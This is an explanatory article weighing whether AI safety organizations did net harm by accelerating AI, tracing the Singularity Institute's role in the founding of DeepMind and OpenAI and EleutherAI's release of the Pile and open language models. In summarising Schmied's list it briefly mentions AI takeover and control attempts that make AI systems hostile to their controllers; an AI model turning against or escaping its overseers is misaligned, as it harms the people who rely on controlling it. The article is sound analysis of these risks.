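# Capability spillovers and harms in the track records of AI safety organizations

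## What it means to say a safety organization did more harm than good

An AI safety organization is a body, usually a nonprofit, whose stated purpose includes reducing the risks of advanced AI. These organizations do technical research, test new models, train researchers, make grants and advise governments. Critics, many of whom work in the field, accuse some of them of making the risks worse.

In the strongest common form of the accusation, critics hold that the AI safety movement helped create DeepMind (founded in 2010 and now part of Google), OpenAI (2015) and Anthropic (2021), which build some of the most capable AI systems in the world. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* quotes a member of the movement who thinks that its ideas and communities played "a pretty substantial role" in founding the three companies and had "a quite large counterfactual effect on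 AI timelines", meaning the dates at which powerful AI arrives. The same person feels quite uncertain about this. Critics and supporters of safety research come closer to agreeing on a milder claim. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023), which strongly supports safety research, says that worry about large-scale AI risk lay behind each of the three companies "to varying degrees". But founders can worry about AI risk without owing their company to a safety organization, so only the history of each founding can show whether such an organization helped create the company.

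Holden Karnofsky has gone further than most people in his position in conceding that safety work may do more harm than good. He co-founded Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of AI safety work, and in 2025 he joined Anthropic, where his wife is a co-founder and the president. In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded that July, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he conceded that his own "ultimate impact on the utilons or whatever" may turn out to be harmful. (A utilon is a half-joking unit of wellbeing.) The host, Rob Wiblin, had asked whether a well-chosen safety project is 60/40 likely to help rather than harm, or more like 51/49. Karnofsky thought it "worse than 51/49", because most people who enter the field hope to improve the next several billion years, and he believes nobody can be confident about that. He would say much the same about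 malaria nets if they were judged by their effect on all future generations. He found 60/40 more reasonable for smaller-scale effects. His doubt was a general one about the very long run. He was not talking about Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, and his remark is not evidence that any particular organization did harm.

### Net effect, counterfactual effect, acceleration and spillover

Suppose ten walkers a year fall on a dark mountain path, and some volunteers put up lights. Each walker is now half as likely to fall, but three times as many people come, so fifteen fall in the first year. The town council had planned to light the path a year later anyway.

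The **counterfactual effect** of an organization is the difference between what happened and what would have happened had it not acted. The volunteers' counterfactual effect was five extra falls, all in the first year, because the council's lights would have drawn the same crowd from the second year on. **Acceleration** is the time by which an action brings forward a given level of AI capability. In the example, it corresponds to the one year by which the volunteers' lights preceded the council's. A **capability spillover** is an increase in what AI systems can do, or in how fast they improve, caused by work meant to make them safer. It corresponds to the crowd, which the volunteers did not want. An organization's **net effect** is its benefits minus its harms, each measured as a counterfactual effect. The volunteers prevented falls by five people who would have walked the path anyway, but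 ten newcomers fell, so on falls alone the volunteers did more harm than good.

An organization can do more harm than good even when it succeeds at what it set out to do. Guest and colleagues describe an AI version of this, the "dangerous valley", in which safety work makes a system safe enough for its developer to want to release it, but not safe enough for the release to benefit society.

The result also depends on what would have happened without the volunteers. If nobody else had ever planned to light the path, the extra falls would recur every year, but if the council's electricians had been due the following week, the volunteers would have made little difference. Much of the argument about AI companies depends on the same question. One sceptic, in the discussion of *The AI people have been right a lot*, thinks that AI would have developed much as it did without the safety movement,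 and that companies would have done some of the safety research themselves because customers do not want a black box. If that is right, the movement did less harm and less good. Harms and benefits should also be counted across the same group. Anyone who blames the whole movement for the founding of three companies should also credit it with whatever good came of its early warnings.

### Four routes to harm

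**Direct technical contribution.** Others may build more capable systems using a safety organization's research, code, data or models. In 2020, EleutherAI, a research collective that has defended open models partly as a help to safety research, published the Pile, a large collection of training text. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) reports that Meta trained one of its language models on the Pile, and that Nvidia, Apple and Anthropic allegedly used it too. Safety research can also help fund more capable models. Guest and colleagues explain that the techniques that make a model safer often make it more useful, so customers pay more for it and the developer has more to spend on the next one. They are less worried about safety researchers finding capability insights by accident, since so many people already look for those insights on purpose.

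Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI 30 million dollars and received a seat on its board. A defender of the grant, writing in *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, considers the seat well worth the money because it bought influence and more emphasis on safety. He thinks the main possible harm is that the grant served as an endorsement and led effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do the most good it can with evidence and reason) to take jobs at OpenAI. He guesses that their joining was good on balance, but he does not think the capabilities work alone was.

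**Legitimacy.** When an outside body tests a model before release, the launch may gain public or political acceptance that the test does not warrant. The usual example is METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, accuses METR and similar bodies of doing free public relations for AI companies. It also says that outsiders take the testers' silence about extinction as neutral confirmation that nothing is urgent. The essay bases this claim on its author's own experience, which is reason to investigate it but does not measure what outsiders believe.

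Safety work can **crowd out** a stronger response, above all regulation. Yew and Judge give an example from 2024, when California was considering a safety bill, SB 1047. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that the "nascency" of the science of testing AI models was a reason not to legislate too prescriptively too early. OpenAI had made a similar argument to the US government the year before. Safety organizations had helped create this science, and its immaturity gave companies a reason to ask for time. Yew and Judge claim only that the tests can also be used to argue for delay, not that they are useless. The example does not establish that the testers' work kept SB 1047 from becoming law.

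The ControlAI adviser goes further and says that testing has drawn people and money away from the fight for regulation. The adviser also says that testing shifts the burden of proof, so the public has to show that a model is dangerous when the company ought to show that it is not. One reader replied that laws do exist, including the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and that testers often helped get such laws passed. Neither the adviser nor the reader estimates what the same people would have achieved as campaigners, and the size of any loss to the campaign for regulation depends on that.

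These routes leave out a good deal of what worries people in the field. Schmied (2026), in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, collected the possibilities that he takes seriously, eight entries in all, and posted them on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2026. One entry is capability spillover, whether through technical work, talent, funding or publicity, and there he calls the three foundings the most infamous example. Another is "safety-washing", work that makes AI look safer than it is. His other entries concern different dangers:

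- bad regulation, a higher risk of conflict between great powers, or too much or too little concentration of power;
- activists who turn people against the cause;
- a takeover by humans that proves worse than the takeover by AI which safety work prevented;
- attempts at control that make AI systems hostile to the people controlling them;
- harm to AI systems themselves, if their interests matter morally;
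- a loss of integrity and clear thinking as the field grows and turns professional.

Schmied's list has no separate entry for crowding out, although one commenter feared that AI safety takes attention from other threats to humanity. Schmied also set aside the idea that safety standards slow down only the careful companies. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* (P(doom) is slang for the probability of catastrophe) defends that idea, arguing that careful companies adopt more tests, develop their systems more slowly, and fall behind reckless ones. Schmied thinks events have partly refuted it, now that Anthropic has taken the lead. He lists things that could go wrong, but he does not believe that AI safety has done more harm than good. He puts the chance that it has been net positive at perhaps 60 per cent, and says he is very unsure of that number.

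### Why acceleration counts as a harm

Most of the charges assume that faster AI progress is worse. Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* gives the reasoning that many people in AI safety accept: badly controlled AI could end the world, nobody yet knows how to control it, and so the best chance is to delay the most powerful systems until somebody does. Each month of acceleration leaves researchers one month less to learn how to control AI, and governments one month less to write laws and hire people who can enforce them.

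Guest and colleagues argue that society should want a high ratio of progress in safeguards to progress in capabilities. By that standard, an organization can speed up AI somewhat and still do good if it speeds up safeguards more. Weighing months of acceleration against research results requires a calculation that rests on some very strong assumptions.

*Quotes*, a collection of remarks on how safety work can backfire, includes an argument by the computer scientist Wei Dai. He argues that company leaders and officials will probably hold back a system while it has a safety problem they understand. Once researchers solve that problem, the system comes out sooner, with the problems that leaders don't understand still unsolved. Research on the well-understood problems would then have low or negative value, however good it is.

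Not everyone accepts the premise. Some people expect safety research to go better later, when researchers have more capable systems to study and work with. Guest and colleagues report this view and concede that it makes today's ratio less important. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett disagrees with most effective altruists about whether to slow AI down. He thinks the case for slowing rests on questionable empirical assumptions, and that slowing AI has become a "sacred" value in the community. A contributor to *Agrippa's Shortform*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions the people who would be helped by AI and hurt by a delay.

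The path example has the same gap, because it counts falls but leaves out everyone who enjoyed the walk. When a commenter raised lost benefits with Schmied, he answered that the delay was not important from a longtermist perspective, which gives great weight to the far future. So part of this dispute is about values. Someone who cares mostly about people alive today could agree with a critic about every date and cause and still count the acceleration as a benefit.

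### Did it happen, could anyone have known, and what about the next grant?

Critics often merge three questions: whether the harm occurred, whether the organization could have foreseen it, and whether anyone should fund the organization now. Each question requires different evidence, and answering "yes" to one does not answer the other two.

Salon (2024) merges the question of what an investor caused with the question of whether he showed good judgement. The article accuses Jaan Tallinn, an investor who fears that the race to build AI as capable as humans could soon end in extinction, of playing "a crucial role in sparking and fueling the AGI race", partly because he invested early in DeepMind. He did invest, but whether he sparked anything depends on whether DeepMind would have found the money elsewhere. The contrast between his fears and his investment is relevant only to his judgement.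 The article also reports that DeepMind's founders had made human-level AI their explicit goal, which is stronger evidence about his judgement because an investor could have known what he was funding.

It is hard to judge fairly, in hindsight, what an organization should have foreseen. Schmied remarks that people knew of every danger on his list, in principle, several years ago, and he doubts that the list is complete. But people can know of a danger in principle without expecting it in their own project. That excuse is weaker for risky projects begun after December 2023, when Guest and colleagues published an account of how safety work can backfire. It included a checklist of precautions, such as having outside critics challenge a project's claim to reduce risk, or sharing some findings only with people who work on safeguards. *Quotes* expresses doubt that a checklist is enough, because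 nobody can weigh the good and bad effects precisely enough to call a project positive or negative without an arbitrary judgement. If so, an organization deserves less blame for a bad outcome, but it also has little ground for promising donors a good one.

Funding decisions depend on what future work will do, so new safety work may be worth funding even if earlier work was a mistake. Guest and colleagues suspect that talk about the dangers of powerful AI once drew people into building it, but that more such talk now has little effect because the public already hears so much about AI's power. Karnofsky, who has an obvious stake in the conclusion, makes a similar argument about people who work at AI companies. He would like AI to progress more slowly, but he expects that if everyone who shares his fears left the companies, progress would slow only slightly and the world would be worse off.

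The ControlAI adviser wants donors to stop supporting outside testing. Past harm alone would not justify that, but the essay gives a reason that still applies. The testers depend on the companies for access to the models, and some have said privately that they would lose it if they criticized the companies in public. An old mistake matters to a donor mainly as evidence about the judgement of whoever will spend the next grant, and it is weaker evidence if the people who made it have left or changed how they choose projects.

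## The Singularity Institute and the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the oldest of the accused organizations, began by trying to speed AI up. (The "singularity" is a hypothetical point at which AI begins to improve itself and progress becomes extremely fast.) Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, founded the institute in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which states on its website that the founders had "the goal of accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI". In its tax filings for 2000 to 2006, the institute gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an online chronology.

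Between 2000 and 2003 Yudkowsky realized that an AI much smarter than people would not necessarily share human morality, so somebody would have to work out how to give it suitable goals, which researchers now call the alignment problem. The institute moved most of its research to this problem but kept the idea of building the AI too. In 2001 it had begun developing a programming language, Flare, for that purpose. It cancelled Flare in 2003, but the words about creating a self-improving AI stayed in its tax filings for three more years. There is little doubt, then, that the institute once wanted to accelerate AI development. However, its own engineering produced little, and the accusation against it concerns the people it brought together.

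The technology investor Peter Thiel became an important donor. In the winter of 2005–06 he matched other people's gifts to the institute up to a total of $100,000. From 2006 the institute ran the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference on AI, robotics, brain-computer interfaces and regenerative medicine. It sold the conference in 2012.

### The introduction to Thiel

Records or independent reporting support some of the links between the institute and the AI companies. Others rest on a participant's account, and several are inferences from the order of events.

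In 2010 the neuroscientist Demis Hassabis was looking for money to start a company with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do anything the human brain can do. Legg already knew Yudkowsky's circle. He took Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. *Book Review*, an August 2026 post on the blog Millicosm, gives this account, which it takes from *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a history of DeepMind by the journalist Sebastian Mallaby.

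Metz, Weise and colleagues had already reported in the New York Times that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel (*Ego, fear and money*, 2023). They spoke to more than 80 executives, scientists and entrepreneurs for the article. After the introduction, Thiel and his venture capital firm invested £1.4 million (about $2.25 million) in DeepMind, and Thiel became its first major investor. The introduction and the investment both count as documented.

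The details are less certain. Mallaby left Yudkowsky out when he told the story at an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*. He said Hassabis met Thiel at the conference and talked to him about the balance between the bishop and the knight in chess. Thiel invited him to his house the next day, where Hassabis made his real pitch. Metz and colleagues write that Hassabis noticed a chessboard at a cocktail party in Thiel's San Francisco town house and approached Thiel there. The accounts are roughly compatible if Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel and Hassabis then persuaded him.

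Hassabis told the New York Times that he had prepared for the meeting for a year, because he knew Thiel loved chess. If so, he had decided to approach Thiel long before the party, which makes Yudkowsky's introduction look less important. The Summit may have mattered more, because it gave a scientist with no investors a place to find one who already took AI seriously. Thiel had been giving money to the institute for more than four years by then. We can only infer whether the institute had persuaded him that AI was worth backing or he gave because he already thought so.

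### From DeepMind to OpenAI

Elon Musk, who later co-founded OpenAI, met Hassabis about two years after Thiel's investment, at a conference organized by Thiel's fund. The fund had also invested in Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Over lunch at SpaceX, Musk explained that he planned to colonize Mars to escape the dangers on Earth. Hassabis answered that the plan would work unless superintelligent machines followed people there. According to Metz and colleagues, Musk had not thought of that danger and was speechless, and he soon invested in DeepMind. Mallaby tells almost the same story. Only the two men can have known what they said at lunch, so the story remains a participant's claim even when other writers repeat it. If it is true, Musk first heard this particular warning from the head of an AI company.

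Musk may then have helped Google to find DeepMind. *Book review*, a post on LessWrong (the community blog that grew out of Yudkowsky's essays), reviews Mallaby's book and mentions that Musk boasted about his stake to Larry Page, who ran Google. It calls this only a "possibly important" cause of Google's purchase. Metz and colleagues report that Page became interested after he saw DeepMind's system play Atari games. Google bought the company in early 2014 for about $650 million. Hassabis and his co-founders had set the conditions that nobody could use their technology for military purposes and that an independent board had to oversee any AGI. Musk had tried to buy DeepMind himself, but Hassabis pointed out that Musk did not have the computing power.

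In July 2015 Musk and Page argued at Musk's birthday party. Page welcomed a future in which many kinds of intelligence would compete and the best would win. Musk said the machines would destroy humanity, and Page called him a "specieist" for favouring humans. A few weeks later Musk had dinner with Sam Altman, who then ran a start-up incubator, and several researchers. That summer Musk hosted the first meeting of DeepMind's ethics board, at SpaceX. By the end of the year he and Altman had started OpenAI. Mallaby reports that Hassabis was angry because Musk and another guest had listened to DeepMind's plans at the board meeting and then "used what they had heard to double-cross him".

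It is well documented that OpenAI was partly a reaction to Google's purchase of DeepMind, but Musk's reasons are harder to establish. Metz and colleagues cite his belief that Page was dangerously optimistic and his anger at losing DeepMind. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Mallaby put more weight on ambition. He said Musk wanted to dominate the industry of the century, and he credited Altman with suggesting a rival lab that they could present as more virtuous than Google. Mallaby interviewed Hassabis for more than thirty hours and never spoke to Altman, so his account of OpenAI's founding probably favours DeepMind's perspective. Musk's motives matter here because the institute's ideas could have contributed to his fear but are very unlikely to have contributed to his ambition.

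Altman wrote of Yudkowsky in a tweet of 3 February 2023 that "eliezer has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023). He added that Yudkowsky had got "many of us" interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when few people took AGI seriously, and "was critical in the decision to start openai".

Altman's tweet doesn't settle the matter, though people often quote it as if it did. *The end is nigh*, a Spectator article by Alton, cites it as a sign of how far Yudkowsky's influence reached. Altman had no part in DeepMind's funding, so his claim about it is second-hand. He has first-hand knowledge of OpenAI's founding, so his claim about that deserves more weight, but the tweet doesn't explain what "critical" means. Yudkowsky's essays might have convinced the founders that AGI was possible, or frightened them into wanting to build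 it before Google did. Altman also had an obvious reason to share out the responsibility, because he was more or less replying to a man who had been publicly blaming people like him for what he expected to be the end of humanity. The account of Yudkowsky's part in founding OpenAI is therefore a participant's claim, and neither Metz and colleagues nor Mallaby, in his talk, mentions him when describing how the company began.

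### What would have happened without the institute

Hassabis had been set on AI since his teens, so he did not need the institute to interest him in it. UX Magazine's *Inside The Infinity Machine* dates the start of Mallaby's story to 1994, six years before the institute existed, when Hassabis was at Cambridge and concluded that formal logic was not enough to build intelligence. In the intervening years he started a company that tried to put early AI into computer games, and he later took a doctorate in neuroscience to learn how the brain does what programmers could not. Legg's case is less clear, because he moved in the same small world as Yudkowsky. The Millicosm *Book Review* describes him as a believer in superintelligence long before he met Hassabis, which leaves open who convinced him.

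The institute's help could have been decisive in funding DeepMind. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that in 2010 Hassabis had "no plan B" and that nobody else was crazy enough to invest in an AI company whose first product was clearly more than a decade away. Thiel got half the company for about two million dollars, and Hassabis would probably have held out for more if he had had another offer. The low price supports Mallaby's account, even though founders like to tell such stories about themselves.

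This shortage of money did not last. In the autumn of 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, and two of his graduate students published a paper on a neural network (a program that learns from examples) that could recognize everyday objects with surprising accuracy. Baidu, the Chinese internet company, offered the three of them $12 million to join it, and Hinton decided to hold an auction. DeepMind dropped out early, Microsoft gave up after bidding $37 million, and Google beat Baidu with a bid of $44 million, although the three had no product. Nobody in these accounts connects the institute with Hinton's result. By then Thiel no longer wanted to put more money into DeepMind, partly because AI had become too mainstream for him.

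Once companies were paying that much for AI researchers, a team like Hassabis's could probably have found money elsewhere. On that reasoning, Yudkowsky and the Summit brought DeepMind's founding forward by about two years, from late 2012 to 2010. This estimate is only an inference from the dates. The difference could be just a few months if Hassabis would soon have reached Thiel some other way. DeepMind might never have existed if its founders would otherwise have given up or taken separate jobs at Google. Thiel's money and Hassabis's ambition were also necessary, so Yudkowsky would be only partly responsible even for a two-year difference.

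Speeding up one company by two years also speeds up the whole field by much less than two years. DeepMind's early strength was in combining deep learning, in which a neural network learns from large amounts of data, with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The combination produced AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, when most researchers had expected that to take another ten years. If DeepMind accelerated anything directly, it was this kind of work. Chatbots came instead from the transformer, a type of neural network that Google's researchers invented and OpenAI built in ever larger versions. DeepMind was slow to see how well larger transformers would work, and the LessWrong reviewer thinks it fell behind for a while as a result.

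The charge of acceleration therefore depends heavily on whether Musk and Altman would have started OpenAI without DeepMind. Google would still have had Hinton's group, and Page would still have held the views that alarmed Musk. But Musk would have had no stake in DeepMind to lose to Google, and he might not have heard the warning over lunch. Without those two causes, his late-night quarrel with Page seems less likely to have led to a rival company, though it still might have, and no source settles the question.

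The institute would bear less responsibility if somebody was bound to start a race anyway. The LessWrong reviewer thinks Mallaby leans towards that conclusion, and disagrees with it. According to one sentence in the book, competition with China made it almost impossible to stop competition inside the United States. The reviewer isn't sure whether this is Mallaby's opinion or Hassabis's, but thinks it is wrong. Treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons show that countries more hostile to each other than the United States and China can still cooperate. The reviewer also points out that Mallaby has by then spent many pages showing how Altman and Musk set off a race for reasons that had nothing to do with China.

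Mallaby's public remarks suggest a narrower view. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that lab leaders are caught in a race that they "can't escape", but he also called for an AI version of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would make little sense if he thought that nothing could stop the race. Someone can believe both that no single company can stop racing once several have begun and that the race need never have started. One reader of the LessWrong review emphasized the second point, blaming humanity's danger on "an inebriated argument between Musk and Page". But if something that small could start a race, something similar could have started one a year or two later. The evidence supports at most the claim that OpenAI's founding in 2015 was avoidable, not that the leading AI companies would otherwise still be cooperating today.

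Sources disagree about when the race began. The Millicosm review dates it to OpenAI's founding, but Mallaby describes DeepMind as "super chill" for years afterwards because it was well ahead and had little to fear. By his account, the pressure came with ChatGPT in late 2022, which OpenAI rushed out because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch something similar. Hassabis told Mallaby afterwards that this was war. If Mallaby's account is right, the harm that critics attribute to a 2010 meeting came twelve years later, through many decisions that Yudkowsky had no part in.

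### Better leaders or an extra competitor

Yudkowsky's defenders argue that even if he did help to create DeepMind and OpenAI, this may have been good. In their view, somebody was going to build AGI, and it is better for the field to be led by people who have heard the arguments about extinction than by a hedge fund or large technology company that had never considered them. A commenter on *AI #16*, a roundup of AI news on LessWrong, says the best hope is for a safety-conscious lab to reach powerful AGI first, keep it contained and study it.

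People who make this defence can point to Page as a concrete alternative. Without DeepMind, he would have run one of the strongest AI programmes in the world while looking forward to a contest between humans and machines, and he would not have had to deal with founders who had refused a larger payout from Facebook because Mark Zuckerberg would not accept their safety conditions. DeepMind's people also contributed to government work on AI safety, which a hedge fund's probably would not have done. Hassabis suggested an international conference on AI safety to Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, who held one in 2023. One of DeepMind's scientists later became chief scientist of Britain's AI Safety Institute, the government body that studies the risks of advanced models.

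The same argument for OpenAI has weaker support. Achiam (2023) judged Altman's record on safety "Far from perfect" but "way better than most alternatives". He wrote this a few days after OpenAI's board tried and failed to remove Altman, and he disclosed that he worked at the company and stood to profit from it. He had opposed commercializing AI in 2019, so he was not an obvious supporter. But he was comparing Altman with whoever else might run OpenAI, which does not establish whether the world is better off with OpenAI in it.

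Critics answer that the founders who most feared AI added a second serious competitor to the field. In 2023, Zvi complained in *AI #2* that Musk, who had founded OpenAI to compete with Google, was planning another company to compete with OpenAI. When Altman said that he lost sleep over the idea of having "already done something really bad by launching ChatGPT", *AI #16* argued that founding OpenAI was more likely to have been the mistake. By then, about fifteen people who were unhappy with OpenAI's commercial direction had left and founded a rival, Anthropic, in 2021. Each new company promised to be more careful than the one before, but also added to the pressure on the others to move quickly.

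The defence works better for DeepMind than for OpenAI. If Google was going to have a leading AI lab in any case, DeepMind's founders took places that less worried people might have filled. OpenAI was an additional lab, so for the defence to hold, it had to make Google safer or turn out so much safer than Google that its own success was worth the added competitive pressure. Musk would say that a world with Google alone was worse, because a single company led by Page would have controlled the technology. This is a serious argument, and its strength depends on how much one fears a monopoly compared with a race.

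According to the LessWrong review, Hassabis had hoped for something closer to a monopoly, with the best researchers working together on a single project like the Manhattan Project. OpenAI's founding ended that hope. It is doubtful that one careful lab could have stayed alone for long, since Baidu and Microsoft were already bidding for researchers in 2012.

Despite its founders' good intentions, Google DeepMind no longer has the oversight board they bargained for, and according to the Millicosm review it now sells military technology to the government. The Wire's *The People Who Are Building AI Don't Know What They Are Doing* counts OpenAI's nonprofit board among the failed attempts at governance that Mallaby records. In November 2023 the board tried to force Altman out because its members no longer trusted him, but it gave way within five days under pressure from investors and employees.

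Mallaby defends Hassabis's sincerity but thinks a lab leader has little power to make AI safe. If one or two companies are careful and eight are not, he argues, the world is no safer. He sees why Hassabis stays, since leaving to become a professor would not slow anyone down. But this reasoning also weakens the defence of the introduction, because it matters less who runs a lab if competition leaves them so little choice. Lab leaders can also leave their posts, and in August 2026 Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported that Hassabis was handing over the daily running of DeepMind to become Alphabet's chief scientist and the lab's chair.

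### What the institute produced

The institute's own work counts in its favor. In June 2001 it published *Creating Friendly AI*, a long analysis of how to design an AI that keeps goals compatible with human values even while it rewrites itself. Yudkowsky's 2004 paper, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, addressed which human values such an AI should follow. Both appeared when AI could hardly recognize a picture of a cat. MIRI describes itself as the first organization to work on aligning superintelligence as a technical problem, and TIME (2023) calls Yudkowsky one of the founders of the field. The institute went on to run workshops, pay for groups of researchers elsewhere to hold their own, and help organize a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico that brought wider attention to the risks of AI. It later kept much of its research secret, which makes the technical results harder to judge.

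The benefits, like the harms, should be judged against what would have happened without the institute. Other people would surely have noticed the alignment problem eventually. Hinton, whose understanding of neural networks did not depend on Yudkowsky, left Google over ethical concerns after ChatGPT appeared. But that was two decades after *Creating Friendly AI*. If the institute brought serious alignment work forward by even a decade, that gain is longer than the roughly two years by which it may have brought forward DeepMind. This comparison is rough, because a year of early alignment research, done by a handful of people with no powerful systems to study, is worth much less than a year of the field's work today.

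Warnings about AI are also difficult to separate from excitement about it. Anyone who wants to convince an audience that superintelligence could kill everyone must first convince them that somebody can build it, and some listeners will remember that claim better than the warning. Musk, for example, responded to the warning in Hassabis's remark about Mars by buying a share in an AI company.

Since 2023 the institute has put much of its effort into calling for a halt to AI development. Yudkowsky had announced in April 2022 that its new mission was "Death With Dignity", because he put the chances of human survival at zero. The following February he talked about the danger on a podcast and was surprised that people listened. In March 2023 he called in TIME for a complete stop to the development of powerful AI, with international agreements that would allow governments to bomb data centres that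 broke the rules. The article came up at a White House press briefing. In 2025 the institute drafted an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, and Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

This campaign is less likely than the early essays to lead people to join AI companies, because it tells them to stop building AI and reaches a public that already knows how capable AI has become. Its effect on policy is unclear. MIRI admits that it did too little, writing that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency". Its published history does not answer Altman's charge that Yudkowsky had a large effect in the wrong direction. The history includes the Summit but never mentions DeepMind or OpenAI.

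## EleutherAI's open language models

The case against the Singularity Institute depends on introductions and ideas, whose effects are harder to trace than those of EleutherAI's releases. EleutherAI published a dataset, several language models and the software to train and test them, and anyone could download all of it. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded the group in July 2020 as a server on the chat platform Discord. OpenAI had recently announced GPT-3, a language model (a program that learns to predict text) with 175 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. OpenAI let people use GPT-3 through an online service but did not release the parameters, and the founders wanted a version that everyone could study. According to Open Source Initiative's *Episode 3*, the project began with Leahy joking about giving OpenAI "a run for their money".

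Leahy had copied an OpenAI model before. According to the online biography *Connor Leahy*, he reproduced GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, in his dormitory room in 2019, while OpenAI was withholding the full version. People at MIRI reportedly persuaded him not to release his copy because doing so would set a bad precedent.

Safety was one of EleutherAI's purposes from the start. In *EleutherAI*, Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), themselves members, describe the group as one of the few open research groups deeply involved in AI safety. They write that the early members were mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. These people wanted a public model both for general research and to prevent companies from hiding the dangers. The group became a nonprofit research institute in early 2023.

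### What it released

At the end of 2020 EleutherAI published the Pile, 825 gibibytes (almost 900 gigabytes) of English text for training language models. It combined 22 sources, including medical papers, computer code, court opinions, patents and Wikipedia. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Pile* that they included code in the hope that models would get better at programming, and mathematics problems because language models were bad at mathematics. They trained models of GPT-2's size and got better results with the Pile than with ordinary web text. If the Pile accelerated AI, it did so by making models more capable, which was one of its aims.

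The language models followed over the next two and a half years.

| Release | Date | Parameters | GPT-3's size in comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | March 2021 | 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion | 65 times the larger version |
| GPT-J-6B | June 2021 | 6 billion | 29 times |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 20 billion | 9 times |
| Pythia | 2023 | 70 million to 12 billion | 15 times the largest version |

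Phang and colleagues report that GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B were each the largest openly available English model of their type when they came out. Pythia, a family of models of many sizes, had a different purpose. Its models were all trained on the same data in the same order, so that researchers can compare a small model with a large one, or the same model early and late in training.

### The case for release

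EleutherAI explained on its blog why it meant to release a large model. It argued that the first AI powerful enough to transform the world might be little more than a bigger GPT-3, so safety researchers should study such models while they are still harmless. To see how a model works inside, researchers need its parameters as well as its answers. They also need a large model, because some abilities do not appear in small ones. GPT-3 had existed for a while without causing a catastrophe, so EleutherAI was confident that another model of that size would not cause one.

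The post also argued that secrecy would not protect anyone. It estimated that OpenAI had done more than 99 per cent of GPT-3's damage by publishing the paper, which told everyone that a simple design would work if they spent enough money on it. The post listed six large models that companies and institutes in the United States, China and South Korea had already built. It assumed that the most dangerous 1 per cent of users would cause more than 99 per cent of the harm, and that nobody could keep the technology from them. On those assumptions, keeping models closed would mostly hinder people studying how to defend against misuse. The post compared language models to a Photoshop for text, and pointed out that society had coped with faked pictures without banning Photoshop.

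Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) argued in *GPT-NeoX-20B* that releasing the model would help safety researchers more than it helped the leading companies. Those companies already had better models and employed far fewer people to study ethics and alignment than to improve capabilities. The paper acknowledged risks "due to the potential acceleration of capabilities research" but judged that the benefits were greater. It also warned that this conclusion depended on the circumstances of this particular release.

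Gao and colleagues had made the same concession more than a year earlier, writing that the Pile "could potentially accelerate AI timelines". EleutherAI therefore cannot claim that nobody foresaw the harm. It replied that halting technological development is close to impossible, and that people can solve the alignment problem only by building systems and learning from their failures. The first reply does not answer the objection, because speeding up AI leaves less time to prepare even if nobody can stop it. The second is stronger, but it supports building models for experiments, while the Pile was useful to anyone building a model, for any purpose.

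### Did safety researchers need the models?

Researchers used EleutherAI's models in their work. Black and colleagues describe a study led by Yasaman Razeghi that compared GPT-J's answers to arithmetic problems with the text of the Pile, its training data. GPT-J did much better on sums that appeared often in that data, which suggests that it was partly recalling answers rather than working them out. Leahy's favourite examples include a paper from David Bau's laboratory that used GPT-J to study how to find and edit the facts a model has stored. He also mentions that Redwood Research, a safety organization, used the GPT-Neo models.

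The Pythia models made further studies possible. *Pythia* (2023) reported experiments on reducing gender bias, on how models memorize their training text, and on how the number of times a term appears in that text affects what a model learns. Other groups also used the models. *Hidden Holes* (2024), for example, examines the internal structure of language models using topology, the mathematics of shapes and holes.

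These uses don't show that the research required new, larger models. GPT-2 was already public, and some people in the alignment field told Leahy to make do with it. They asked him to name three experiments he would run on a larger model. He answered that he could, but that this missed the point, which was to study the models very closely and see what he found. He says most of what he knows came from doing this. That is a reasonable way to start a new science, but it gives little idea of how much safety research would have been lost without EleutherAI's models.

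By early 2022 researchers also had alternatives from companies, including Meta's FairSeq models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. Black and colleagues compared the largest of these with their own model, GPT-NeoX-20B, on 32 tests. GPT-NeoX-20B scored higher on 22 and lower on four, and the difference was too small to call on the other six. That is an improvement, but it would hardly determine whether a researcher could do a study.

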